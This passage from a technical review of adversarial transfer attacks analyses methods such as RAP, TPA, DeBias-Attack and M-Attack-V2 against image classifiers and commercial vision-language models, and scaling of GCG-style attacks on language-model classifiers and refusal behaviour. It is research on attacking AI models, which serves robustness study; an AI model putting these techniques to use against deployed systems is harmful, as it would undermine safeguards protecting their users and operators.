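Success rates can hide these changes in loss. If the target makes the chosen mistake whenever its loss is below 0.1, the original attack succeeds from step 2 to step 8, even though the target's loss rises for most of that time.

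### The analogy with overfitting in training

The same pattern occurs when training a model. The model's error on its training data keeps falling, while its error on test data falls at first and then rises as the model fits peculiarities of the training set. In a transfer attack, the surrogates correspond to the training data, the targets to the test data, and the perturbation to the model's weights. This analogy has been useful for designing attacks such as Admix, which is based partly on Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples.

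But the guarantees behind generalisation depend on having many training examples, drawn at random from the same source as the test examples. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, start from a standard result called a PAC-Bayes bound. It limits the gap between average training loss and expected test loss to

√( (KL + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

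Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, and KL measures how far the training data moved the solution from an assumption made in advance. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, δ is 5%, and KL is zero, its most favorable value. With 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 0.025. With four, the bound allows a gap of 0.85, which is almost no guarantee. Many transfer attacks use a single surrogate, which corresponds to n = 1, where the formula divides by zero.

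Attackers also choose their surrogates from whatever open models are available. Zheng and colleagues give the example of attacking a vision transformer with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The two networks may share training data, but they differ in architecture and training method, so they are not random draws from one population of models. Zheng and colleagues warn that applying the standard bound anyway risks misleading conclusions. The analogy is still a good reason to expect overfitting, but an attacker can't use it to work out how many steps are safe.

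### Flat and sharp solutions

Even when the target closely resembles the surrogate, an attack can fail because its solution lies in a narrow dip in the surrogate's loss. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 50u² at a distance u from the bottom of a narrow dip, and 0.1 + 0.5u² at the same distance from the bottom of a broad one. The narrow dip gives the lower surrogate loss, 0 compared with 0.1. But if the target's loss surface is the same except shifted by a distance of 0.2, the narrow solution has a loss of 2.0 on the target, while the broad one has a loss of only 0.12.

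RAP, the attack by Qin and colleagues whose step curves appeared earlier, looks for the broad kind of solution. It replaces the ordinary objective with

minimise over x: the maximum of L_S(x + n) over all n with no entry larger than εₙ

For each update, RAP estimates the worst n again by starting at n = 0 and taking several sign-gradient steps that raise the attack's loss. In the example above, a search radius of 0.2 gives worst-case losses of 2.0 and 0.12, so RAP would favor the broad dip.

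Chen, Feng and colleagues give the best theoretical argument for flatness in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*. They argue that for any small change to a network's weights, some change to the input has nearly the same effect on the output. An adversarial input that still fools the network after every nearby change to the input should therefore also fool it after small changes to the weights, so it would work on a family of similar models. On this argument, the changes n in RAP's search stand in for target models that the attacker can't inspect.

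The argument covers targets with the surrogate's architecture and slightly different weights. Separately trained networks usually have very different weights, even when they share an architecture. RAP can fail to help with a more distant target, as in the two-coordinate example. The surrogate's loss there has the same curvature everywhere, so RAP's worst-case search still leads to a = 1, b = 4. Flatness protects against a small shift in the loss surface, but the target's best value of b is 4 away from the surrogate's.

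The experiments support RAP despite this limitation. In targeted attacks from DenseNet-121 on ResNet-50, Qin and colleagues found that the basic attack's success rate fell from 6.5% at 100 steps to 5.0% at 400, but rose from 7.7% to 12.8% when RAP was added. Over the same range, Admix's success rate fell from 32.6% to 29.3% without RAP and rose from 48.3% to 53.0% with it.

RAP also makes more gradient passes per step, but Qin and colleagues' results include a comparison that controls for this. They added either RAP or ten random resizings per step to the same targeted attack, so both versions made about the same number of passes. On Inception v3, the resizings raised success from 10.9% to 11.2%, while RAP raised it to 28.3%. On DenseNet-121, the two were close, at 76.9% and 78.2%. The worst-case search seems to improve transfer more than extra passes alone, at least on the harder target.

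Other researchers have had less success with RAP. In untargeted attacks from ResNet-50 on DenseNet-121, Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 36.4% for RAP and 39.1% for the plain momentum attack. Qin and colleagues had reported 95.0% and 85.8% for the same architectures and budget. Because the plain attack's results also differ by about 47 points, the two teams' models or implementations must differ substantially, and neither result is enough to judge how well RAP works in general.

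### Does flatness guarantee transfer?

Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, argue that it does not. They define D as the target's loss minus the surrogate's loss on the same input, and bound its expected square:

E[D(x+δ)²] ≤ E[D(x)² + C‖δ‖²‖∇D(x)‖²] + (1+C)·E[‖δ‖²‖∇log F(x+δ)‖²] + 2·E[‖δ‖² Σᵢ|∂²log F(x+δ)/∂xᵢ²|]

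Here δ is the perturbation, F is the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label, and C is a constant no larger than 1. The first expectation on the right measures how much the two models differ on the original image, which the attacker can't change once they have chosen a surrogate. The next measures the slope of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial input, and the last measures its curvature.

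Fan and colleagues treat a small slope as flatness, but they point out that a small slope can coexist with a large curvature. They illustrate this with sin(x²), which has a peak at about x = 1.25, where its slope is zero but its second derivative is −6.28. An attack that minimises only the slope at one point could stop there and leave the curvature term large.

This objection is fair against attacks that penalise the gradient at a single point, but weaker against RAP, which searches a whole neighbourhood. Moving 0.2 to the right of that peak lowers sin(x²) from 1 to 0.86, and a worst-case search of that radius would account for the drop.

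The theorem also does not show that any flat example transfers badly, because it gives only an upper bound, which can be large when the quantity it limits is small. One step of the proof substitutes x + δ for x in an integral over all images, which is valid only if every image gets the same perturbation. Another step assumes the alignment condition, which is that the surrogate's and target's gradients have a non-negative dot product at the adversarial input. This condition fails from step 3 onwards in the two-coordinate example, so the bound does not cover the kind of overfitting in which further steps do harm. The example is a simpler proof that flatness isn't enough, because the surrogate's slope shrinks to zero and its curvature stays constant while the target's loss rises.

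From their bound, Fan and colleagues built an attack called TPA. It raises the surrogate's loss, since it is untargeted, and penalises the average size of the gradient at random points around the current input:

minimise over δ: −L(x+δ) + λ · E[‖∇L(x+δ+Δ)‖]

Here L is the surrogate's loss for the correct label, Δ is a random offset, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the gradient is close to zero throughout a neighbourhood, it can't be changing quickly there, so the penalty controls both slope and curvature. In effect, TPA optimizes for a stricter kind of flatness. Its success is therefore evidence that flatness is a useful aim, even though, according to the theorem behind it, flatness doesn't guarantee transfer.

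Fan and colleagues ran TPA and competing attacks for 20 steps on 10,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Against a vision transformer, TPA succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for RAP and 43.1% for the momentum attack. But TPA estimates its penalty from two gradients at each of ten random points, which implies 21 gradient passes per step, compared with one for the momentum attack. Twenty steps is also a short run for RAP, which Qin and colleagues found slow to start. TPA is strong in this comparison, but the results don't establish how much of its lead comes from the theory.

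TPA's success rises and then falls as λ increases, because too strong a penalty favours flat regions where the surrogate's loss is not high enough. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) makes the more general point that flatness-based attacks must stay strong as well as seek flat regions.

More recent measurements link flatness with transfer but do not show that flatness causes it. In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), adding one method to five existing attacks made all five flatter and more successful on unseen models. The method was designed to keep a perturbation effective when it is shifted slightly, and that property could explain the gain just as well as flatness. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), RAP beats PGN, another flatness-based attack, on MobileNet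 (89.1% to 85.9%) but loses to it on a vision transformer (23.7% to 50.7%). A single measure of flatness on the surrogate could not predict both results.

Chen and colleagues' own measure has a similar problem. They changed the surrogate's weights at random and recorded how much its output on each adversarial input moved. Across 100 inputs made with the momentum attack, those with smaller movements tended to have stronger effects on VGG-16 (correlation −0.64). But the measure did not rank different attacks reliably. With the smallest weight changes, PGN scored worse than the momentum attack (0.224 to 0.193, where lower is better), yet PGN succeeded on a vision transformer 49.2% of the time and the momentum attack 11.7%. Chen and colleagues blame insufficient sampling. Another possibility is that small weight changes are a poor model of a different architecture.

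Zheng and colleagues, who include some of RAP's creators, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. Their bound on the target's loss adds a penalty for sharpness to one for the difference between the surrogate and target populations, so flatness helps if the surrogates also represent the target well enough. Their attack therefore runs RAP's search separately on each of several diverse surrogates. Both sides now treat flatness as one influence among several and disagree mainly about how to measure it.

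### Removing surrogate-specific directions

A more direct remedy is to estimate which part of the gradient is peculiar to the surrogate and subtract it. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, do this for models that match images with captions. Their method, DeBias-Attack, optimises a second perturbation on the average of all images in the dataset, plus a little random noise. That picture has almost no recognisable content, so they reason that the perturbation mostly reflects the surrogate's own tendencies. They add it to the original image and compute a reference gradient, g_R, there. They then correct the main gradient, g_M:

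corrected gradient = g_M − β · [max(g_M · g_R, 0) / ‖g_R‖²] · g_R

The bracket measures how much of g_M lies along g_R, and β sets how much of that part to remove. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the bracket is zero and the method changes nothing.

To a first approximation, the correction helps on a target if g_T · g_R is negative, makes no difference if it is zero, and may hurt if it is positive. In the two-coordinate example, an ideal reference gradient would point only along b. Removing that component completely would leave b at 0, and the target's loss would fall towards zero. In practice the method adds the corrected gradient to an ordinary one and keeps only the sign of the sum, so the correction affects only the pixel values where it changes that sign.

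Yu and colleagues tested different values of β, the strength of the correction, using ALBEF as the surrogate. Against one version of CLIP, a model with a different design, success at disrupting caption retrieval rose from 56.9% without the correction to 70.1% at β = 0.9. The uncorrected attack otherwise uses the same procedure, so extra passes do not explain the gain. The size of the gain is less certain, since success was 66.5% at β = 0.8 and 63.9% at β = 1, but every strength they tried beat no correction by at least 4 points.

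Against TCL, a model more like ALBEF, the correction lowered success slightly, from 93.3% to 91.9%. This drop would follow from the first-order condition if the two models share some of the directions that the method removes. The evidence is weak, though, because the paper's main results list 97.7% for the same attack and target.

Yu and colleagues also checked the correction against the gradients of held-out targets, which they used only for analysis. The difference between the corrected and uncorrected perturbations had an average cosine with the target's gradient of 0.0082 for TCL and about 0.001 for two versions of CLIP. Two random directions in a 224 by 224 colour image typically have a cosine of about ±0.003, so the CLIP values are tiny for any one image. The effect is still fairly consistent, because the corrected perturbation did better on 76% and 79% of trials against the two versions.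 The check did not measure the sign of g_T · g_R, on which the theoretical argument depends.

### What do these explanations predict about longer runs?

| Explanation | Prediction for extra steps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | They help until g_S · g_T turns negative, which happens later for similar targets | Demontis and colleagues tested alignment across surrogates, not during a run |
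| Overfitting, by analogy with training | Success rises and then levels off or falls; a wider range of simulated models delays this | Liang and Pun's runs of up to 500 steps fit the prediction |
| Flatness | Ordinary attacks stall in narrow dips, while attacks that seek flat regions keep improving | Qin and colleagues tested this directly, with mostly favourable results |
| Slope and curvature | Controlling both limits the loss of strength on the target; the bound gives no stopping point | Fan and colleagues compared only 10 and 20 steps |
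| Surrogate-specific bias | Corrected attacks drift less, so they should benefit from longer runs | Yu and colleagues used eight steps in their experiments |

The flatness prediction has the most direct support, but Qin and colleagues' results include an exception. Without RAP, the success rate of a targeted attack that randomly resizes the image rose from 54.8% at 100 steps to 62.6% at 400 when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Random resizing may itself steer the attack away from narrow dips, or it may simulate a wider range of models, as the training analogy suggests. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

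Fan and colleagues' comparison can't separate them either. Doubling the number of steps raised TPA's success rate from 99.1% to 99.7% on DenseNet-121 and from 99.3% to 99.5% on EfficientNet. They conclude that the attacks converge within ten steps, but both rates were already so high that neither could have risen by even one percentage point.

A more informative experiment would record g_S · g_T at every step of a long run, using a target with accessible gradients. If overfitting works as in the two-coordinate example, the dot product should turn negative at about the step where the target's loss starts to rise. If it stays positive while the target's loss rises, the more likely cause is that the steps are too large for the first-order approximation, and smaller steps should help.

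## What do more gradient passes per step add?

Averaging several gradients before each update usually improves transfer, and in the best test so far, most of the gain came from the first five gradients. Averaging cancels random variation between views of the image. It cannot cancel a consistent difference between the surrogate and the target, and adding more views does not correct the gradient if the views themselves shift it in a worse direction.

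### Ways to spend several passes on one update

Attacks differ in what they average over. Scale-invariant attacks use darker copies of the image, at a half, a quarter or an eighth of the original pixel values. Admix mixes in other pictures. VMI-FGSM uses variance tuning. It samples random points near the current input and corrects the next step using the difference between their average gradient and the gradient at the input itself. Some attacks on vision-language models use enlarged random crops of the image.

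Attackers also have reason to average gradients when a defence is randomised. Such a defence might add fresh noise to every input before classifying it, so the same image produces a different gradient each time. The attacker runs the image through the defence several times and averages the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

The kind of view and the number of views are separate choices. An attack can resize the image at random at every step and still compute only one gradient per step, so it uses many sizes over a run without extra passes. Switching this resizing on and off tests the kind of view but does not directly test the effect of K.

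### What averaging removes

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, write the gradient from view k as μ + ξₖ. Here μ is the average gradient over all possible views and ξₖ is the deviation of this particular view. They bound the variance of an average over K views:

Var ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

The variance of a single view, σ², is the average squared length of ξₖ, and ρ is the average correlation between the deviations of two views. The bound comes from expanding the squared length of the averaged deviation into a sum of K² dot products, divided by K². K of these products pair a deviation with itself and contribute σ² each, and the other K(K − 1) pair the deviations of two different views and contribute at most ρσ² each.

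With σ² = 1, the bound takes these values:

| Views per step (K) | Bound if ρ = 0 | Bound if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.1 |

When ρ is 0.1, the first nine extra views remove 0.81 of the variance, an average of 0.09 each. The next ninety remove 0.081, an average of 0.0009 each, so each extra pass reduces the variance by about a hundredth as much as before. The variance cannot fall below 0.1, however many views are added.

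The second term is noise that the views have in common. Zhao and colleagues interpret it as the useful direction that different crops share, but that direction is μ, which the formula has already subtracted. If an attacker draws the views independently and nothing else varies, their deviations are uncorrelated and the floor disappears. A floor appears when the views in a step share something random. For example, Zhao and colleagues' attack aims all the crops in one step at the same randomly altered version of the target picture, so an unlucky alteration skews all their gradients together.

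The attacker wants a gradient close to the target's gradient, g_T, and μ belongs to the surrogate. The expected squared distance between the averaged gradient and g_T is

‖μ − g_T‖² + Var

Averaging shrinks only the second part. If the first part is 2, raising K from 10 to 100 in the example uses ten times as many passes but lowers the total by less than 4%, from 2.19 to 2.109. In the two-coordinate example above, the surrogate's gradient had no noise, yet the target's loss still started rising after the third step.

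### Ten crops per step

The bound comes from work on M-Attack-V2, a targeted attack on vision-language models. At each step, its predecessor, M-Attack, takes one random crop of the altered picture and one of the target picture, then adjusts the altered picture to make the crops' encodings more similar.

Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack's gradients have little similarity from one step to the next. They held the target crop fixed, drew two random crops of the altered picture and compared the gradients where the crops overlapped. The cosine similarity was below 0.1 when the overlap was less than 80% of the total area the two crops covered. In the full M-Attack, where the target crop also changes, the similarity was close to zero.

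They attribute this to the surrogates, which are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts its input into a fixed grid of patches, so a small shift changes the contents of every patch. The gradient pattern of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stayed consistent when the crops overlapped heavily, so crop averaging may have less noise to remove from its gradients.

M-Attack-V2 raises the similarity between steps to about 0.2. A rough calculation shows what ten crops could contribute to that. If two single-view gradients have a similarity of c, two independent averages of K views have a similarity of about

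Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c)

If c is 0.024, which would look like zero on a plot, averaging raises it to 0.2 at K = 10 and 0.71 at K = 100. Averaging could therefore explain the whole rise, although much of the noise would remain at ten crops. But M-Attack-V2 also makes the target steadier, so the measured rise can't be attributed to K alone.

The attack changes four things at once. It averages ten crops per step, adds two similar pictures to the target, uses a different form of momentum and attacks a different ensemble of four surrogates. With 300 steps, that makes 12,000 passes per picture. On 100 picture pairs, its success rate was 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 40% and 85% for M-Attack. (Success here means a similarity score of at least 0.3, a lower bar than the 0.5 in the tests described earlier.)

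Zhao and colleagues also removed components one at a time, which isolates the effect of K better:

| Version of the attack | GPT-6 Luna (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58 | 68 |
| One crop per step instead of ten | 44 | 57 |
| One crop and no extra target pictures | 32 | 49 |
| Ten crops, no momentum | 46 | 70 |

Using ten crops instead of one added 14 points on Luna and 11 on Astra. M-Attack scored 24% and 40% on these models, and more than half of the improvement over it came from the other changes.

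Even those 14 and 11 points are uncertain. Across the paper's experiments, the complete attack at its default settings scored from 58% to 76% on Luna and from 60% to 69% on Astra. The commercial models' replies also vary from one query to the next. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because removing the extra crops also lowered a second measure, which counts matching keywords in the replies, on both models.

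There is less evidence beyond ten crops. Raising K from 5 to 40, with eight times as many passes, increased success from 62% to 70% on Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol. On Luna, success varied between 58% and 80% with no consistent trend. Success on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash was already above 90% throughout. Zhao and colleagues ran K = 100 and found that the optimisation progressed somewhat better than with K = 10, but they give no success rate on any target for that run.

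### Repeated draws through a randomised defence

A cleaner test of K comes from attacks on purifiers, defences that try to wash the perturbation out of an image before a classifier sees it. Diffusion purifiers add random noise to the image and then remove it with an image-generating model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, optimised images through one fast diffusion purifier and tried them on other defences. They ran PGD for 40 steps with a budget of 4, a quarter of the usual size, and changed the number of random draws per step:

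| Draws per step | Passes | No purifier (%) | Mean filter (%) | JPEG (%) | DiffPure (%) | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 69.0 | 86.6 | 67.4 | 49.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 200 | 87.6 | 94.2 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 400 | 89.2 | 95.4 | 84.8 | 67.4 | 21.4 |

Averaged over the four targets, success rose by 13.9 points from one draw to five, but by only 2.3 points from five to ten. The variance formula predicts diminishing returns like these. The draws are independent, so ρ is zero and the variance falls from 1 with one draw to 0.2 with five and 0.1 with ten. The first increase in draws removes eight times as much variance as the second, and it raised success about six times as much.

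The running times depend on memory. Five draws fit in the graphics processor's memory together and took almost no extra time. Ten did not fit, so gaining the last 2.3 points took nine times as long.

Wang and colleagues also show that averaging does little to make up for a poor surrogate. They optimised the attack through a simpler randomised defence, which adds noise and then blurs the image. The attack beat that defence every time but succeeded against DiffPure only 7.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% when they optimised through the diffusion purifier.

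### When the views themselves do harm

*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) found that random resizing, which researchers often leave on by default in transfer attacks, helps or hurts depending on how the surrogate was trained. Jiang and Chen ran the momentum attack for ten steps on 1,000 ImageNet images, with and without a random resize at every step. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, resizing raised success on all four targets, from an average of 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it lowered success on all four, from an average of 76.0% to 65.7%.

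The two surrogates share an architecture, so the difference lies in their training. Jiang and Chen varied the strength of that training using a series of ResNet-50 models, each hardened against perturbations of a different size. The target was Swin-B, a transformer:

| Perturbation size in training (out of 255) | No resizing (%) | With resizing (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
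| 0.5 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
| 1 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

Against a second transformer, ViT-B/16, the change was close to zero at the two weakest levels of adversarial training and clearly negative only at levels of 2 and above. The turning point therefore also depends on the target.

These runs use one resized copy per step. Jiang and Chen have some evidence that averaging more copies would not prevent the drop in success. They added resizing to an attack that alters the image's frequencies and averaged 20 draws at every step. Success on Swin-B still fell from 54.1% to 44.5% with the adversarially trained surrogate, while it rose from 73.8% to 79.8% with the ordinary one.

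Their explanation weighs the noise that averaging removes against the change of direction that resizing causes. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is a useful direction plus random noise, and let r be the squared length of the useful part divided by the variance of the noise. A single ordinary gradient then has a similarity of about √(r/(1 + r)) to the useful direction. Resizing turns the useful part through an angle whose cosine is c, and averaging leaves a fraction q of the noise (relative to the useful part), so the similarity becomes

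c · √( r/(r + q) )

Jiang and Chen measured r at about 1 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 37 for the adversarially trained one. With illustrative values of c = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the ordinary surrogate's similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.86 because averaging removes a lot of noise. The adversarially trained surrogate's similarity falls from 0.99 to 0.90, and even unlimited averaging (q = 0) would leave it at 0.90.

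Direct measurements mostly agree with this account. Averaging gradients over 20 resized copies changed the gradient by 93% and 92% of its original length on the two surrogates. Compared with a single unaltered gradient, the average had 94% less variance on the ordinary surrogate but 38% more on the adversarially trained one, where resizing introduced more randomness than averaging removed.

But this explanation fails for one model in the table. The ResNet-50 with the strongest adversarial training had gradients as noisy as an ordinary model's, and averaging reduced that noise to 3%, yet resizing still caused a 6.6-point loss. A numerical rule that Jiang and Chen derived from a related version of the model predicted the right direction for only two of seven new surrogates. The effect was also smaller on CIFAR-10's small images and within 1.5 points of zero on CIFAR-100.

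The effect also depends on the kind of alteration. When Jiang and Chen tested resizing and shifting separately, resizing lowered transfer from adversarially trained surrogates by 9.7 points and shifting lowered it by 2.3. Both improved transfer from ordinary surrogates, and shifting improved it more. A researcher who tests a defence with an adversarially trained surrogate and leaves resizing on could therefore underestimate the attack's success by about ten points.

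### Spending the extra passes before the attack

BMAT, whose running times appeared earlier, uses its extra gradient passes to learn a starting point for the attack. It works in rounds of several inner steps, each of which updates both the perturbation and the surrogate's weights from one backward pass. The weight updates make the surrogate resist the perturbation, which forces the perturbation to rely on less fragile features. At the end of each round, BMAT checks the perturbation on a second model and adjusts the starting point. After the last round, it runs ordinary PGD from that point.

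Liu and colleagues compared these loops with simply running PGD for longer. The surrogate was ResNet-50, and the averages below cover ten targets:

| Attack | Counted passes | Mean success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 13.4 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 14.1 |
| BMAT, 2 rounds of 5 inner steps, then 10 steps | 20 | 17.2 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 13.7 |
| BMAT, 3 rounds of 10 inner steps, then 10 steps | 40 | 18.6 |

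Liu and colleagues report gains of 25.87% and 41.45%, which are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, BMAT leads by 3.0 and 4.9. The choice of PGD without momentum as the baseline also favours BMAT. Attacks of that kind stop benefiting from extra steps almost immediately, so giving PGD 40 steps was unlikely to help.

The pass counts are not quite equal either. Three rounds of ten inner steps plus ten final steps already total 40, without counting the gradients BMAT needs to adjust its starting point, including at least one per round through the second model.

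The second model, Inception v3, is a larger problem for the comparison because PGD doesn't use it, and four of the ten targets belong to the same family or combine its features with another design. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test, replacing Inception v3 with a randomised version of the surrogate made by sampling its weights. BMAT averaged 18.9%, compared with 13.4% for ten-step PGD. But PGD averaged 16.4% when it attacked a randomised surrogate of this kind without BMAT's loops, so the loops may account for only about 2.5 points of the 5.5-point difference.

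Running time grew slowly as Liu and colleagues enlarged the loops, but success grew unevenly:

| Rounds | Inner steps per round | Running time (seconds) | Mean relative gain over PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PGD) | 0 | 6.82 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 8.78 | 21.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.13 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.73 | 35.3 |

One round with one inner step produced more than half of the largest gain. Increasing the inner steps from one to four then added almost nothing. This suggests that the new information in the extra gradients, which comes from a second model and altered weights, matters more than the number of gradients.

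In an experiment on image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, the two kinds of extra pass helped against different targets, which supports that reading. Learning the starting point alone made the attack much stronger against convolutional networks but slightly weaker against Setr, a transformer. Adapting the weights as well reduced that gain a little but reversed the loss against Setr.

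### More views or more steps?

None of the experiments described so far fixes the total number of passes and varies how they are divided between steps and views per step. Liu and colleagues come closest, but they divide passes between steps and preparation. Wang and colleagues used 40 steps throughout, so their five-draw attack made 200 passes. They did not try 200 steps with one draw each.

Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 with 100 steps beats M-Attack with 500 on all six commercial models they tested. M-Attack-V2 took a fifth as many steps but used twice as many gradients from each surrogate, because 100 steps with ten crops require 1,000 gradients and 500 steps with one crop require 500. It also benefited from the other three changes.

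Steps and views may partly substitute for each other, because momentum averages gradients across steps without extra passes. If each step's total is 0.9 times the old total plus 0.1 times the new gradient, and the noise is independent from step to step, the total has one nineteenth of the variance of a single gradient. Using 19 views per step would reduce noise by the same amount, as long as gradients from several steps ago still point in a useful direction. Wang and colleagues' attack has no momentum, which may be one reason extra draws helped it so much.

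Taking several small steps with one view each is not exactly equivalent to averaging the views in one larger step, because many attacks keep only the sign of the gradient. Suppose five views give one pixel value gradients of 9, −1, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is 1, so an attack that uses all five in one step raises the value by a full step, α. An attack that takes five steps of α/5, with one view each, raises it once and lowers it four times, for a net decrease of 0.6α. Separate steps give each view equal weight, while averaging first lets one large gradient outweigh four small ones, even though the large one may not be the one that transfers.

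A direct test would use the same images and targets for every run and give each run 3,000 gradient passes per surrogate, split into 300 steps of ten views, 600 steps of five or 3,000 steps of one. The step size and momentum would need to be retuned for each split, because settings chosen for 300 steps could put the 3,000-step run at a disadvantage.

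## Does success grow predictably with attack compute?

Success grows predictably with compute when the attacker can work directly on the model under test. In a large study of language models, the odds of success rose roughly as a power of attack compute. There is less evidence on transfer, and the results are less regular. Many transfer success curves flatten as compute increases, and some turn down. The language-model test that seems to show a firm limit allowed only ten steps.

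A scaling law is a stated curve whose constants researchers fit on small budgets and then use to predict results at larger ones, so an upward trend alone is not enough. A curve fitted to all the available points has not yet been tested this way. A law that predicted accurately would let a developer who can run only 100 steps estimate what an attacker running 100,000 would achieve.

### Four candidate curves

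Let C be the attack compute and p the success rate. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), successes divided by failures, so a success rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. The other letters in the formulas are constants to fit.

| Curve | Formula | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log compute | p = c + d · log₁₀C | Adds d to the success rate |
| Power law | p = A · Cᵃ | Multiplies the success rate by 10ᵃ |
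| Log-odds law | p/(1 − p) = 10ᵇ · Cᵃ | Multiplies the odds by 10ᵃ |
| Saturating exponential | p = S · (1 − e^(−C/C₀)) | Large at first, then almost nothing near the ceiling S |

The first two curves eventually predict success rates above 100%, so they can hold only over a limited range. The other two stay within bounds, with the log-odds law approaching 100% and the saturating exponential levelling off at S.

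Small budgets can leave the choice between them wide open. Suppose a developer measures 2% success with one unit of compute and 3.9% with ten, and fits each curve to those two results:

| Compute | Straight line (%) | Power law (%) | Log-odds law (%) | Saturating exponential (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 15.0 | 13.9 | 3.9 |
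| 1,000,000 | 13.5 | 112 | 56.3 | 3.9 |

A third measurement at 100 units would rule out some of the curves, but the power law and the log-odds law would still be almost impossible to tell apart, because they differ clearly only once attacks often succeed.

### The log-odds law for white-box attacks

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that the log-odds law describes direct attacks on language models well. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers for six tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, or which of two conversations is more harmless. A seventh task measured whether chat models refuse harmful requests.

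On the six classification tasks, an attack succeeded if the model misclassified an example it had previously classified correctly. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), a co-author of the paper, explains that they chose classifiers so that nobody has to debate whether a reply was harmful.

The researchers ran three attacks. One was GCG, the gradient-based attack whose cost per step appeared earlier, for up to 128 steps. The others were BEAST, a search that needs no gradients, and a baseline that tries random text. Success rose smoothly with compute for all three. When Howe and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the odds against the logarithm of compute, the points lay close to a straight line:

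log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) = a · log₁₀C + b

Raising 10 to the power of each side gives the log-odds law:

p/(1 − p) = 10ᵇ × Cᵃ

The constant b sets the odds at one unit of compute, and a sets how fast they grow. When success is rare, the odds nearly equal the success rate, so the success rate also grows as Cᵃ. When failure is rare, the failure rate shrinks as C⁻ᵃ.

If a is 0.3, ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 10^0.3, which is almost exactly 2. A success rate of 2% means odds of 0.0204. Doubling them gives 0.0408, or a success rate of 3.9%. Reaching 50% from there is expensive, because the odds have to grow 49-fold in all:

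| Exponent a | Success after ten times the compute, starting from 2% | Compute needed to go from 2% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.9% | 430,000 times as much |
| 1 | 17% | 49 times as much |
| 2 | 67% | 7 times as much |

All three exponents are realistic. On the Qwen2.5 classifiers, the fitted exponents for GCG are roughly between 1 and 2. For the random-text baseline on Pythia, they are mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 on the two tasks that compare conversations.

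These results are for direct attacks. GCG used the gradients of the model it was tested on, and the other two attacks also tried their candidates on that model. The paper uses "transfer" in a different sense, to mean whether training a model against one attack also protects it against another.

Howe and colleagues express attack compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain the model. This choice of unit does not affect the exponent, because dividing C by a constant changes b but not a. A software bug undercounted FLOPs for the largest Pythia model on the spam task, so the researchers rescaled the count to match the other models. This correction should not affect the exponent either, for the same reason.

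On the spam task, an attack that used one millionth of pretraining compute succeeded about 50% of the time against Pythia models. After a small amount of adversarial training, which used ten times as much compute as the attack, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Success still rose smoothly with attack compute, so the defence shifted the curve without changing its shape. Each time the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to maintain a 2% success rate.

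The fits cover runs of up to 128 steps. The log-odds law describes these data well, but the researchers did not test whether a line fitted to short runs predicts the results of longer ones.

### Does the law carry over to other models?

Even within one family of models, a curve fitted on one model poorly predicts results on another. Howe and colleagues fitted a second line for each task, relating the exponent a to the logarithm of model size. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in a that size accounts for. A negative change means extra compute helps the attacker less on larger models.

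| Attack | Models | Task | Change in a for a tenfold larger model | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Pythia | Film reviews | −0.42 | 0.78 |
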